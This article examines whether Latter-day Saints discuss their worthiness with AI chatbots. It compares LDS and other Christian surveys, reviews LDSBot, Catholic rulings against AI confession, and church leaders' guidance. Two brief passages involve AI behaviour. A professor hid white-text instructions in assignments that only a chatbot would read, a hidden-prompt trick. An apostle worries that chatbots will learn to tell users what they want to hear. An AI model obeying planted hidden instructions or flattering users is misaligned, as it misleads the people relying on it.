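Very active members are about one and a half times as likely as others to be Silicon Saints, but roughly six in ten of them belong to another type. Their views on an AI coach may differ less from those of other members. If approval depended only on type, about 43% of very active members and 37% of the rest would approve of one, which is a small gap. This estimate is rough because it applies the 2025 approval rates to shares from both years.

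Active members also have more occasions to use AI for religious purposes. They give talks, teach lessons and sit for temple recommend interviews, while someone who rarely attends has little reason to want help with these. Part of the link may reflect how often members face such tasks rather than how much they trust AI.

### Could age explain the link?

Silicon Saints are younger than the other types. If young members were also much more active in the church, age could produce a link between activity and AI even if activity itself made no difference.

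But younger members would have to be far more active than older ones. Suppose 70% of Silicon Saints and 30% of Spiritual Skeptics were under 45. For age alone to explain why 60% of the first group and 40% of the second were very active, 75% of members under 45 would have to be very active, compared with 25% of older members.

Other surveys have found nothing like that. Religion News Service's *Younger Mormons are highly devout in some ways but less in others* describes a 2022–23 survey by Jana Riess and Benjamin Knoll, in which 68% of Generation Z members said they attended church every week, about the same as the oldest members. They were as likely as millennials and Generation X to hold a temple recommend. But they were less likely than older members to read scripture daily (only one in five did) or to give the main Sunday service the highest rating (31%, compared with two-thirds of the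 oldest group). Among members generally, age could not explain much of the link and might even hide some of it.

Miles and Cardon's sample may be different because BYU–Idaho students recruited part of it. Most students there are probably active in the church, since they need a bishop's endorsement to stay enrolled, and they have had good reason to learn to use chatbots. If they mainly recruited classmates, they added a group of people who were young, active and used to AI. Age could then explain more of the link in this sample than in the church as a whole.

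Members with more education are more likely to attend church regularly, according to Pew data reported in The Salt Lake Tribune's *For Latter-day Saints, higher education is linked to higher church attendance. Why?* (2026). If they also use AI more at work, education could also help explain why active members are more comfortable with it. A habit of giving favorable answers could produce the same pattern, since a respondent who agrees with everything will appear both very active and keen on AI.

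### Religious practice and moral advice

A link between religious practice and asking AI for moral advice also appears among Americans generally. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 348 US adults in March 2025 and 347 in September 2025 through Prolific, an online research panel. They balanced the samples by sex, age, ethnicity and politics, and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

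Participants who attended services and prayed more often also tended to seek moral advice from a chatbot more often. They rated how often they did each from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more), and the researchers averaged the ratings for attendance and prayer into a score for religious behavior. The correlation between that score and seeking advice from AI was 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Religious behavior therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often participants sought advice.

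The researchers then adjusted for age, education, income, social status and political views. In both studies, each extra point of religious behavior was still associated with 0.3 more points on the advice scale. On average, someone at the top of the religious scale would score about 1.8 points higher than someone at the bottom with the same background. Age and education did not explain the link in these samples, so it is more plausible that the Latter-day Saint pattern would remain after the same adjustment. But more than half the participants were Christians of all kinds, and samples this small would normally include only a handful of Latter-day Saints.

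Zheng and colleagues also tested what might explain the link between religion and asking AI. A trait can help explain it if religious people have more of that trait and if, among equally religious people, those with more of it ask AI more often. Multiplying the slopes of these two relationships gives the part of the link that runs through the trait. In the first study, each point of religious behavior was associated with 0.256 more points on a scale of seeking moral advice from 13 sources that were neither AI nor religious. Each point on that scale was associated with 0.882 more points of seeking it from AI. The product, 0.226, is about 70% of the whole link.

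| Part of the link between religious behavior and asking AI | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking moral advice from many other sources | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Seeing chatbots as a moral authority | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Other traits in the model | About 0 | 0.01 |
| Left unexplained | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Whole link | 0.32 | 0.36 |

By this account, religious people ask chatbots for moral advice mainly because they consult more sources of every kind. If this is true of Latter-day Saints, a member who asks a chatbot about worthiness is also likely to ask a spouse, a friend or the bishop.

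The first explanation is weaker than the table makes it look. Participants used the same seven-point scale to rate how often they asked AI and how often they asked everyone else, so people who tend to choose high numbers would create some of the connection. The September study weakens the second explanation, because religious people were no longer clearly more inclined to see chatbots as a moral authority once the researchers adjusted for background. Each study also questioned people only once, so neither can show that religious practice causes anyone to consult AI. People who like discussing moral questions may be drawn to both.

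### Familiarity and availability

Miles and Cardon wanted to learn whether members were heeding their leaders, not why members turn to chatbots. Their results are most relevant to one likely reason, familiarity, which The Salt Lake Tribune linked to members' falling suspicion of AI.

Familiarity with AI may well have helped raise approval. Someone who has already asked a chatbot about a work problem and a quarrel with a relative may find it easier to ask about worthiness. But differences among the three types suggest that using AI is not enough. Compartmentalizers use it often and Spiritual Skeptics avoid it, yet their approval of an AI coach differed by only 11 points in 2025. Silicon Saints and Compartmentalizers, who both use AI regularly, differed by 39 points. Approval seems to depend largely on whether a member thinks faith is an appropriate use of AI, although the way the researchers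 sorted people may have exaggerated the gap.

A bishop is a volunteer, usually with a job and a family, while a chatbot will answer at two in the morning. That makes availability an understandable motive for asking AI, though it is harder to measure. In their second study, Zheng and colleagues asked how accessible people found chatbots for moral advice. The positive link between religious behavior and asking AI was about as strong among people who found chatbots hard to reach as among those who found them easy to reach, and any difference was small enough to be due to chance.

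Access to other sources of advice had a clearer effect. The link between religious behavior and asking AI was stronger among people who had more of the 13 other sources available. One would expect the opposite if religious people turned to chatbots because they had nobody else to ask. The result did not hold when the researchers used people's own ratings of how religious they were, so it needs to be replicated. It is also weak evidence about members who have plenty of people to talk to but cannot face any of them on a particular night.

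### Shame, and a bishop one knows

A person may find it easier to describe a sin to a machine, which will not look shocked or treat them differently next Sunday. In KUER's *It's no human bishop, but LDSBot is here to chat about faith* (2025), LDSBot creator Josh Coates said the chatbot suits hard conversations about faith because it is "so patient and so kind, much more so than most humans".

Zheng and colleagues measured fear of negative judgment and found that religious people had no more of it than others, so it could not explain why they consulted AI more. This is weaker evidence against shame as a motive than it sounds. The questionnaire measured a general worry about what other people think, and someone who rarely worries about that may still dread telling a bishop about an affair. The researchers were also trying to explain a difference between more and less religious people, so shame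 would not show up if it pushed both groups toward chatbots equally.

Research on empathy gives some support to both sides. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI can help people feel heard, but that labeling a reply as AI's work weakens the effect. They also cite 2026 research by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, in which people rated AI's empathy higher than humans' but still chose to receive empathy from humans. Members who use a chatbot know that a machine is answering, so they may lose some of the comfort. Neither result shows whether people admit more to a machine. To find out, researchers would need to compare what similar people disclose when they believe a program or a person is reading.

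Latter-day Saints may have particular reasons to avoid their bishop, who lives nearby, may know their parents or employer, and can restrict their privileges. They can ask a chatbot how serious something is without starting any process. Active members have the most to lose from a bishop's decision, which could be another reason they are more open to AI.

Reluctance to face bishops is a poor explanation, however, for why approval rose when it did. If it were driving the change, approval of discussing worthiness with AI should have grown faster than approval of ethical advice, since most ethical dilemmas never reach a bishop. Instead, both rose by about 70% of their starting levels. Members seem to have become more comfortable with personal advice from AI in general, though reluctance to see the bishop may still explain why particular people use a chatbot.

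### What people ask LDSBot

LDSBot offers a partial record of what members type, which surveys of approval cannot show. Coates, a former computer programmer, launched it in 2023 through the B.H. Roberts Foundation, an independent nonprofit in Salt Lake City that supports education about the faith. In August 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database of church material. Its makers program it to be "faith-positive". When KUER asked both chatbots why the church had so much money, LDSBot cited the church's teachings on prudence and its humanitarian work, while ChatGPT listed tithing, investments and businesses, and put frugality fifth.

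In August 2025 LDSBot had about 1,500 users a day and had held nearly 800,000 conversations. By early November the total was 900,000, or roughly four or five per user. Its daily users are few compared with the church's membership, and some may not be members.

LDSBot is busiest on Sundays. People consult it about talks they are giving or lessons they are teaching, and some ask it questions while their teacher is speaking. Coates told the November 2025 conference that more than 90% of users were sincerely looking for information about faith, scripture, policy or doctrine.

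Coates sorted the queries by subject, which often doesn't show why someone asked. A question about the law of chastity could come from a teacher preparing a lesson, a teenager curious about the rules or a married man who has just broken them, and all three would probably count as doctrine. More people may therefore use LDSBot to think about their own worthiness than the categories show.

Coates showed the conference a few dozen queries, many of them very personal, and interpreted them as a first step people take before seeing a leader. The would-be missionary who hoped, but did not know, that God was real fits that description well, because the answer might determine whether they ask for an interview. A member unsure whether a sin is serious enough to need confession is in a similar position.

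Zheng and colleagues' results give Coates's view some support, since people who asked AI more often also tended to ask other sources more often. But Patrick Mason, a historian of the church at Utah State University, told KUER that members who turn to AI instead of a bishop, friend or relative may miss part of what builds faith. His worry applies most to people who consult only the chatbot, and LDSBot's conversation counts don't show how many users later went to see their bishop.

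## Are other believers doing the same?

Members of other churches also ask AI questions about faith, and some surveys suggest they trust it at least as much as Latter-day Saints do. But the results vary widely with the question asked. About one in nine American adults seem open to spiritual advice from AI in one survey, and nearly one in three in another.

### Barna: high trust and high anxiety

The higher figure comes from Barna Group, a company that researches American Christianity. Its partner, Gloo, is a "faith-technology platform," according to Movieguide's *Most Pastors Are Already Using AI*, so it has a commercial interest in how churches use technology. In November 2025 Barna surveyed 1,514 US adults online, with quotas for age, gender, race or ethnicity, region, education and income.

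According to Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, 30% of adults agreed that AI's spiritual advice deserves as much trust as a pastor's, as did 39% of Generation Z and 44% of millennials. Among practicing Christians, 34% agreed and 60% disagreed. Barna usually defines practicing Christians as Christians who attend church at least monthly and say their faith is very important to them.

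Barna also asked people how far they would trust AI's advice in different parts of life. Among practicing Christians, 48% would "completely" or "somewhat" trust it with growing spiritually. That was the lowest of the seven figures Barna published for them; the highest was 61%, for achieving financial stability. Among the 442 Protestant pastors who answered a separate online survey that December, only 12% would trust AI with spiritual growth, and 6% with finding meaning or purpose.

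Among the same practicing Christians, 83% worried about AI misinterpreting scripture, 73% about people losing their faith because of it, 72% about it replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders, and 65% about it acting as a replacement for God. At least 31% must both trust AI with their spiritual growth and worry that it will get scripture wrong. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, called the data "genuinely confounding". The data are less puzzling if people trust themselves to spot a bad answer but doubt that others will. Many Silicon Saints showed the same mixture of trust and worry in 2025.

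Practicing Christians also used AI more often. Barna found that 44% used it often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults and 29% of non-practicing Christians. Church activity was similarly linked to openness to AI among Latter-day Saints.

Barna understates its margins of error. It gives 2.0 points for the adults and 2.8 for the pastors, but the standard 95% formula gives 2.5 and 4.7 for random samples of those sizes. The margin for practicing Christians is wider still, at roughly 5 points if they made up a quarter of the adults, or about 380 people. The gap in AI use is much too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the gap between 34% and 30% on trusting AI as much as a pastor.

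### Pew: no role at all

A Pew Research Center survey, reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict Barna's. Pew questioned 5,023 adults online or by telephone from June 9 to 15, 2025. They came from a panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random, and the margin of error was 1.6 points.

Pew asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role at all in ten areas. For "advising people about their faith in God", 73% chose no role at all, the highest share of any area. Only 3% wanted a big role and 8% a small one, and most of the rest were unsure. By comparison, 66% said AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

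Americans were much more open to AI providing mental health support, with 46% wanting it to play at least a small role. A member who feels guilty and anxious may think of a conversation about worthiness as emotional support, while a church leader would be more likely to see it as religious counsel.

### Protestant churchgoers and their pastors

From September 2 to 7, 2025, Lifeway Research, which studies Protestant churches, surveyed 1,200 churchgoers who attended services at least once a month. Forty-four percent agreed that they saw "nothing wrong with my pastor using Artificial Intelligence to help in sermon preparation", while 43% disagreed. Sixty-one percent agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity".

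In Lifeway's survey, more committed churchgoers were less accepting of AI. Among those who attended one to three times a month, 48% accepted pastors using AI to prepare sermons, compared with 42% of those who attended more often. People with evangelical beliefs were also less accepting than those without (40% versus 49%). The survey left out people who rarely attend and asked about the pastor's use of AI, not the churchgoer's own, so it doesn't refute the pattern among Latter-day Saints. But it is a reason not to assume that devotion and openness to AI go together in every church.

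Lifeway Research's *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* is based on phone interviews, held between September 2 and 24, 2025, with 1,003 Protestant pastors chosen at random from a list of churches. Ten percent said they regularly used AI for ministry, and 32% said they were experimenting with it. Another 56% were waiting for better examples, avoiding AI or ignoring it. The most common concern, shared by 84%, was that AI-generated content must be edited on the assumption that it contains errors. A majority (55%) also objected that God has always shared his word through people, and AI isn't a person.

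Christianity Today (2026) carried these findings in April 2026, but they came from the same September interviews and not from a new wave.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Barna and Pew asked about different things. Barna asked whether AI's advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's. A person can agree with that while trusting neither, and the 30% of adults who agreed include people with no religion and no pastor. Pew asked what AI *should* do for people in general. Someone might reject that role for AI and still ask a chatbot what a verse means.

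About a third of practicing Christians told Barna that they had turned to AI for spiritual guidance or Bible questions in the past month. Baptist Standard's *Barna Research suggests more Christians are adopting AI* reports that 22% to 25% use AI for faith-related questions, compared with 38% to 66% for everyday tasks such as finding recipes. If those faith-related figures are for separate uses, such as interpreting scripture and seeking guidance, a third could have done at least one of them. In Barna's *Insights on Tech, Media and Faith in 2026* (2026), about four in ten say AI has helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth, but that figure isn't limited to the past month.

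Even a third looks high compared with Pew's data on the general public. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults from its random panel about chatbots, and 49% said they used them. If practicing Christians used chatbots at the same rate, about two-thirds of those users would have had to ask about religion within a month for the total to reach a third. Barna's respondents may be keener on technology than most churchgoers. Some may also have counted looking up a psalm and reading the AI summary above the search results, which is very different from asking for spiritual direction. In Pew's survey, 60% said they read such summaries.

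Differences in how Pew and Barna recruited respondents probably widen the gap between Pew's 11% and Barna's 30%. Online surveys that fill quotas usually rely on opt-in panels, where careless and false answers are a particular problem among young adults. Barna's highest figures come from the two youngest generations it reported, so they deserve the most caution. Still, careless answers seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the two surveys asked very different questions.

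Survey results on pastors' AI use can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Movieguide reports that only 13% of pastors told Barna they did not use AI at all, whereas 56% told Lifeway they did not use it for ministry. A pastor who uses a chatbot only to plan vacations would be counted in Lifeway's 56% but not in Barna's 13%. Barna found that 41% used AI for the narrower purpose of preparing for Bible study, close to Lifeway's 42% for ministry.

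### Has anyone asked about confession?

None of the published Barna, Pew or Lifeway questions mentions confession, sin or moral failings. The Latter-day Saint item about discussing "my personal worthiness" comes closer to those subjects than any of their questions.

The nearest equivalent is a reader survey in the magazine *U.S. Catholic*. Hunter (2026), in *Should you heed AI's spiritual advice?*, reported that 16% of respondents would feel comfortable telling a chatbot something they would not tell a priest, pastor or mentor. Another 12% were neutral and 72% disagreed, 63% of them strongly. The result can't be applied to Catholics generally, because readers chose whether to take part and the magazine had invited them to respond to an essay by a 17-year-old parish youth leader who worried about his generation's reliance on AI.

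In Pew's February 2026 survey, one in ten adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew did not list religion among the uses, but someone who had told a chatbot about an affair would probably have counted that as emotional support or advice. If so, probably not much more than 10% of Americans were confiding their sins to a chatbot in early 2026, and the share could have been far lower.

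### The Catholic answer

Catholic bishops have addressed the question more directly than the pollsters. Their church treats confession as a sacrament in which only a priest can give absolution, so a machine cannot perform it, however good its advice. The German bishops confirmed this at their meeting in Fulda on September 30, 2026. Kathpress' *Deutsche Bischöfe schließen KI-Beichte aus* ("German bishops rule out AI confession") quotes Cardinal Reinhard Marx of Munich, who said that sacraments happen only between people, "and never between human and machine". Bishop Heiner Wilmer, who chairs the bishops' conference, did not expect AI to replace the church but thought it would change religion.

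Austria's bishops went further in November 2026 and adopted rules that limit AI to a supporting role in worship, preaching and pastoral care, according to Spirit FM's *Austrian bishops adopt first rules for AI in the Church*. The same limit applies to the sacraments. Folz (2026), in *Bispos austríacos proíbem inteligência artificial de substituir padres em sacramentos*, reported that the bishops declared it inadmissible to replace human relationships and rites with AI. Because the rules cover pastoral care, they apply to much of the ordinary counsel that people seek outside the confessional.

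AI in a supporting role can still help people prepare for confession. openPR's *New Catholic confession app Holier gives Catholics an AI companion* (2026) is a press release for an iPhone app whose users talk to an AI companion each night, or when they feel tempted. The app turns these conversations into a list of sins to take to a priest. A Catholic who uses it as intended tells the AI about their sins before telling a priest, and LDSBot's creator thinks some Latter-day Saints do the same before seeing their bishops. The press release is advertising and is not evidence of how many people use the app or whether they go on to confession.

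### An avatar in the confessional

Believers have already talked to an AI in a confessional. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) describes an art installation in a Swiss chapel where an animated "AI Jesus" in a confessional box listened to visitors' concerns and answered with words based on scripture. Visitors took it seriously and asked about love, war and suffering.

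The setting invited confession, but those subjects are closer to what someone might raise with a chaplain. The installation shows that people will speak earnestly to a religious chatbot in a confessional, but it is weaker evidence that they will tell it their sins. Visitors to an art project may also be more curious than most churchgoers.

Other religious chatbots have more practical aims. EpiscoBot, for example, draws on Episcopal teachings and texts. Lorenzo Lebrija, an Episcopal priest who helped create it, said that 425 of the denomination's 7,000 congregations have no clergy and that the tool helps lay people who step in to lead (Deseret News, 2026). Latter-day Saint congregations always depend on lay leaders, so a similar need for quick answers about doctrine and policy may help explain LDSBot's appeal.

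### Do Latter-day Saints look unusual?

Comparisons are fairest when they match similar subjects at about the same time. In 2025, about 40% of Latter-day Saints approved of an AI coach for spiritual growth, somewhat fewer than the 48% of practicing Christians who would trust AI with spiritual growth. The 40% is an estimate that averages the three types of Latter-day Saint, weighted by size.

| Subject | Latter-day Saints | Nearest result for other believers |
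|---|---|---|
| Spiritual growth, 2025 | About 40% approved of an AI coach | 48% of practicing Christians would trust AI |
| Preaching, 2025 | 64% approved of AI writing a church talk | 44% of Protestant churchgoers accepted AI help with sermons |
| Accuracy, 2025 | At least 75% of every type worried about inaccurate information | 83% of practicing Christians worried about AI misinterpreting scripture |
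| Private matters, 2026 | 29% approved of discussing worthiness with a chatbot | 16% of responding *U.S. Catholic* readers would tell a chatbot what they would not tell clergy or a mentor |

The largest difference that looks reliable concerns preaching. Latter-day Saints were 20 points more accepting of AI, even though having it *write* a talk goes further than having it help with a sermon. But members give these talks themselves, whereas Protestants were asked about someone who is usually paid to preach. The gap in the last row is smaller, and that comparison is much weaker because a member can discuss worthiness with a chatbot without hiding anything from the bishop.

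Latter-day Saints therefore do not seem unusually willing to use AI in their spiritual lives. The gap between leaders and members also appears among other Christians, as the pastors Barna surveyed were far more distrustful than practicing Christians.

It is harder to judge whether Latter-day Saints' views are changing unusually fast. Copeland said in February 2026 that practicing Christians' views were "shifting", but the figures Barna published with that comment came from a single round of interviews. Neither Pew nor Lifeway has published a second round of its religious questions. The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026. If growing familiarity makes Latter-day Saints more comfortable discussing worthiness with AI, a repeat of Barna's survey should find other Christians moving the same way.

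## What have church leaders said, and does any rule forbid it?

The church's published instructions on AI do not forbid members to discuss their worthiness with a chatbot. Apostles have mostly explained what they think AI cannot do and left members to decide how to use it.

### The first warnings

David A. Bednar, an apostle, spoke about AI in January 2024 at Brigham Young University in Provo, Utah. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, he said AI could help students receive "magnificent blessings" but could also "diminish and suffocate your moral agency". Latter-day Saints use "moral agency" to mean the God-given ability to choose and act for oneself. Bednar asked students not to let fast, easy technology tempt them to avoid the work that brings blessings.

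Two months later, the church issued principles for its own use of AI, which Gong and John C. Pingree, another senior leader, introduced to employees on March 13, 2024. Gong wanted the church to be "neither giddy nor alarmist". The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2024) promised to use AI to "support and not supplant connection between God and His children", to make clear when people were dealing with AI, to safeguard sacred and personal information, and to test AI's output regularly for accuracy. Pingree said the principles were for the church's workforce but "may also be helpful for members".

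Bednar spoke again on November 3, 2024, in a broadcast to young adults around the world from BYU–Idaho. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *An Apostolic Invitation* (2024) reports that he called AI "a set of computer equations" that would treat his listeners as objects "if you let it". He asked them to work out which gospel principles should guide their use of AI and to seek the Holy Ghost's help, but he did not list permitted uses.

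### Gong's speeches in 2025

Gong has made most of the statements since then. He grew up in Silicon Valley, and his father wrote a physics textbook with William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor.

On August 19, 2025, he said at BYU's Education Week that AI "cannot provide inspired divine truth or independent moral guidance", according to The Salt Lake Tribune. No other leader has come closer to addressing the survey's question about ethical dilemmas. He also told members that they would not grow spiritually if they let AI write their talks or do their homework for seminary, the church's religion classes for teenagers.

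Two months later he addressed a summit on AI ethics in Rome. *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Gong, 2025), the text of that speech, contains his bluntest words about confiding in chatbots. He expressed sympathy for people who spend hours a day doing it, but said, "To sit alone with an AI chatbot is really to sit alone," and called it "soliloquy masquerading as dialogue". He said his church was cautioning against "overdependence on AI for companionship, life guidance, or emotional support". He also worried that as chatbots remember more about their users, they may get very good at telling people what they want to hear.

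On November 5, 2025, Gong gave his keynote at the Organized Intelligence conference. Deseret News reported that he asked speakers at general conference, the church's twice-yearly worldwide meeting, not to use AI for any draft of their messages. He did not give ordinary members the same guideline, though he repeated that AI should not write their talks.

### The handbook, and statements since

On December 16, 2025, the church added a section called "Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence" to its General Handbook. LDS365, a website that follows church news, published the full text. Most of the section concerns learning, relationships and church duties. The church says AI is a useful tool for learning and teaching but cannot replace divine inspiration "or the individual work required to receive it". It also warns that interactions with AI "cannot substitute for meaningful relationships with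 God and others".

Two more apostles spoke about technology in spring 2026. In March, Quentin L. Cook told BYU students to use it "as a servant, not a master" (Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, 2026). At the April general conference, Ulisses Soares asked members to use modern tools without letting them replace the voice of the "True Vine", a biblical name for Jesus Christ. The newsletter General Conference Applied (2026) later highlighted that sentence as an invitation to act on.

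Gong's hour-long video followed on June 7. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) quotes its best-known line: "Artificial intelligence can answer questions, but it cannot answer prayers." He recommended AI "for logistics and drafts" but not in place of trusted relationships. It was here that he urged members drawn to confide in chatbots to contact a real person that same day. As Church News (2026) described it, he also gave viewers four things to do:

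- set personal guidelines so that AI does not come between them and God;
- write down three truths about who they are, and keep them in view;
- send someone a handwritten message, or pay a visit;
- spend time in nature with notifications silenced.

By August, Gong was talking about AI as an opportunity. He told BYU's faculty that it would be hard to ban AI completely from classrooms and still expect students to learn to use it (Nielson, 2026, *We can embrace this opportunity*). He asked professors to try AI themselves and to have an AI policy for each class, even one as short as "Do your own work."

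The October 2026 general conference seems to have brought no new guidance. Toone (2026) reports in *Church leaders teach how temple covenants bind members to Christ* that Bednar and Gong both taught about temple covenants. The Salt Lake Tribune found that speakers avoided global issues and focused on members' personal challenges.

### Why leaders object

Leaders give four main reasons, and each has a different bearing on a conversation about worthiness.

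**Revelation comes from God.** Latter-day Saints believe that God still communicates with people, through prophets for the whole church and through the Holy Ghost for individuals. They call this revelation and expect to receive it about their own lives. Gong argues that AI can arrange information but cannot generate truth from God. Because he objects to the source of an answer, his argument would apply even if a chatbot's advice were as good as the wisest bishop's.

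This hardly matters for some questions about worthiness, such as what a temple recommend question means, which a program can look up. It matters a great deal when a member asks "Has God forgiven me?", because Latter-day Saints believe only God can reveal the answer.

Bednar teaches that people are on earth to learn by choosing and acting, so the effort of preparing a lesson or repenting of a sin is part of the purpose of life. He warned young adults that relying too much on AI would make them "spiritually slothful and shallow". In his view, members who produce an impressive talk without doing the work have missed the reason for giving it.

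Bednar's objection also applies to worthiness. A recommend interview ends with members judging their own worthiness, and a member who had let a chatbot decide would be repeating its answer. But a chatbot could also make a member think harder by asking what happened and whom it hurt. How far the objection applies depends on whether the member wants the chatbot to decide or to help them think.

**AI cannot enter a covenant.** A covenant is a binding promise between God and a person, made through a rite such as baptism or the temple endowment. Gong calls the relationships these promises create with God and other people "covenant belonging". In November 2025 he said that AI algorithms "do not love, bless or relate to us by divine covenant". Latter-day Saints believe that every person is an eternal intelligence and a spirit child of God. A machine is neither, so Gong holds that even an artificial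 superintelligence could not take God's place.

Of the four reasons, this one depends least on how capable AI becomes. It explains why a chatbot cannot replace a bishop, who acts for a church that members join by covenant, but it is a weaker argument against consulting a chatbot. A bishop may suggest that a repentant member see a therapist, who need not share the member's covenants and is not thought to replace the bishop.

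**People need other people.** The church's handbook cites the example of Jesus, who listened to others, talked with them and understood their needs, and it encourages members to build genuine relationships with "humility, consistent effort, and patience". Confiding in a chatbot requires little of any of these. Gong's worry applies most to a lonely member who confides only in a chatbot. It applies less to someone who uses one to rehearse a conversation with the bishop and then has that conversation.

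### Rules and counsel

The General Handbook outranks a speech by one apostle as policy because the First Presidency and the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles oversee it (Church News, 2025). But its section on AI contains few direct instructions. Members "should not" use AI to create or spread anything false, misleading, illegal or harmful, and they "should verify" what it produces. The rest of the section mostly describes what AI "cannot" do, without telling anyone to stop using it.

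| Practice | What the church or its leaders have said | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Having AI write a talk, lesson, prayer or blessing | AI "cannot replace" the work and spiritual guidance these need | Discouraged |
| Using AI for research, editing or translation | AI "can be helpful" | Allowed |
| Using AI in place of prayer | AI "cannot answer prayers" | Discouraged |
| Leaders relying on AI to advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters | Leaders "should not" | Instruction |
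| Entering confidential church information into outside AI tools | People with church duties should not | Instruction |
| Confiding more in a chatbot than in a person | Gong invites such members to reach out to someone | Counsel |
| Discussing one's own worthiness with a chatbot | Nothing specific | No rule |

The church attaches no penalty to any of these. None of the temple recommend questions is about AI, so a member should not lose a recommend just for consulting a chatbot.

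For comparison, BYU–Hawaii, which the church also owns, forbids students to use generative AI for an assignment unless the professor has allowed it. The church could adopt such a rule worldwide more easily than most religions could. Deseret News (2026) quotes Doran Katz of Tikvah, a Jewish educational institution, as saying that nobody could expect "centralization like that" in Judaism. Church leaders may have decided against a rule on personal conversations with chatbots, or they may not have considered one.

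Latter-day Saints sustain the apostles as prophets, so a devout member may feel obliged to accept an apostle's invitation even without a rule.

### Does any of it cover worthiness?

The handbook's section on AI does not use the words "worthiness" or "confession." Two of its instructions come close to the subject, but both are in the part about church callings and assignments.

The instruction about sensitive matters applies to leaders. A bishop would probably be ignoring it if he relied on a chatbot to decide what to tell a member who had confessed an affair, but the member could ask a chatbot the same question without ignoring it. The church adds that members who need more than "the spiritual guidance provided by Church leaders" may benefit from competent professionals. It evidently expects leaders to provide spiritual guidance, but it does not tell members to seek it only from them.

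The instruction about confidential information covers "confidential communications", which would include what a member has confessed, so it clearly forbids a bishop from pasting his notes into a commercial chatbot. It does not seem to apply to members describing their own sins, because they are not carrying out a church responsibility.

Of the speeches, Bednar's in November 2024 comes closest to discussing repentance. He said that AI can never "sanctify those who have repented and become baptized", however sophisticated it becomes. To sanctify is to make holy, which members believe God does. Bednar was denying that AI can cleanse anyone of sin, which is a separate question from whether a sinner may talk to it.

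The most direct discussion of confession is unofficial. In *The Church of the Chatbot*, an essay for Latter-day Saint readers in Meridian Magazine, Paul Bishop asks why anyone would confess in a bishop's office when they could tell an algorithm that offers "comforting words but no call to change". Users who dislike an answer can reword the question until they get one they prefer. But Bishop also says a chatbot may encourage someone "too ashamed or isolated" to reach out to a real person.

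Given that concession, a chatbot may have helped with repentance if the member talks to the bishop afterwards, but it has got in the way if the member feels better and stops there. Bishop gives no evidence about which is more common.

### Do the survey answers defy the guidance?

Church leaders accept AI in religious life when it helps a member study or search, but object when it takes the place of God, other people or the member's own effort. The church's *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence* calls AI potentially "a powerful tool for helping earnest seekers of truth" find sources that God has appointed. The Salt Lake Tribune describes leaders as having drawn "a bright red line" between using AI for spreadsheets, which they approve, and for spiritual guidance, which they do not. That is a fair summary of their tone, but it simplifies the position in the church's documents.

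By that standard, the clearest conflict concerns talks, because most respondents in both years approved of having AI write them.

The 42% who approved of AI's advice on personal ethical dilemmas are harder to judge, because members who use AI in different ways could have given the survey the same answer. Gong said AI cannot provide "independent moral guidance", and much depends on the word "independent". A member who lets a chatbot decide whether to report a colleague's theft is treating it as a moral authority, which Gong rejects, but a member who asks it to list the considerations on each side, then prays and decides, is not.

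Approving of discussing worthiness with a chatbot does not contradict any church instruction. It may not conflict with Gong's June invitation either, which concerned people tempted to confide *more* in a chatbot than in someone they know. Any of the 29% who picture a chatbot doing a bishop's work are at odds with the spirit of the guidance, but the survey question did not separate them from the rest.

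### Arguments for a larger role

Some Latter-day Saints who know the warnings well still favor a larger role for AI. Tyler Griffin, associate dean of religious education at BYU, calls it "a gift from God" in KSL's *BYU professor says AI can strengthen faith*. He reasons that God inspired inventions throughout history and that people feared many of them at first.

Griffin once hid instructions in his assignments, in white text that only a chatbot would read, to catch students who misused AI. It worked, but he felt like a policeman and gave it up. Now he tells students what they stand to lose, comparing AI-written coursework to having someone else do their push-ups. He suggests that they begin with their own questions, then use AI to find relevant scriptures, talks and quotations. He says AI used this way can be "a mentor or a friend to walk beside you".

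Griffin was talking about study, but his method could also apply to questions of worthiness. A member troubled by a grudge against a brother could ask a chatbot for scriptures and sermons on forgiveness, read them, pray, and then decide what to do. The member would still be doing the work, as Bednar asks. The risk is that someone who feels guilty late at night may want reassurance more than scriptures and sermons, and the chatbot can provide either.

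Kim B. Clark's proposal addresses more of the leaders' objections. Clark, an emeritus General Authority Seventy (the rank of leaders below the apostles), used to run the church's schools and universities. Deseret News reported that at the November 2025 conference he suggested a custom AI tutor for their students. The church would build and govern it in a private system, train it on gospel principles and course material, and limit what it could discuss. Students would do their own reading and write their own essays before the tutor gave them feedback. A related AI coach would help them with internships and other practical work.

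Clark compared the system to the Liahona, a compass that God gives a prophet's family in the Book of Mormon. He imagined another "divinely inspired technology", this one for "instruction, feedback, counseling, correcting and guiding". Counseling and correcting are also a large part of a bishop's work. If a church-run program could safely counsel and correct students in their education, one might also be able to help a member prepare to repent.

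In the Book of Mormon, the Liahona worked only while the travelers had faith and were diligent, and it stopped when they quarreled. But a chatbot will answer a careless or defiant user as readily as a sincere one. Clark said that the benefits of AI depend on the kind of relationship people form with it, and he proposed it as a tutor rather than a confessor.

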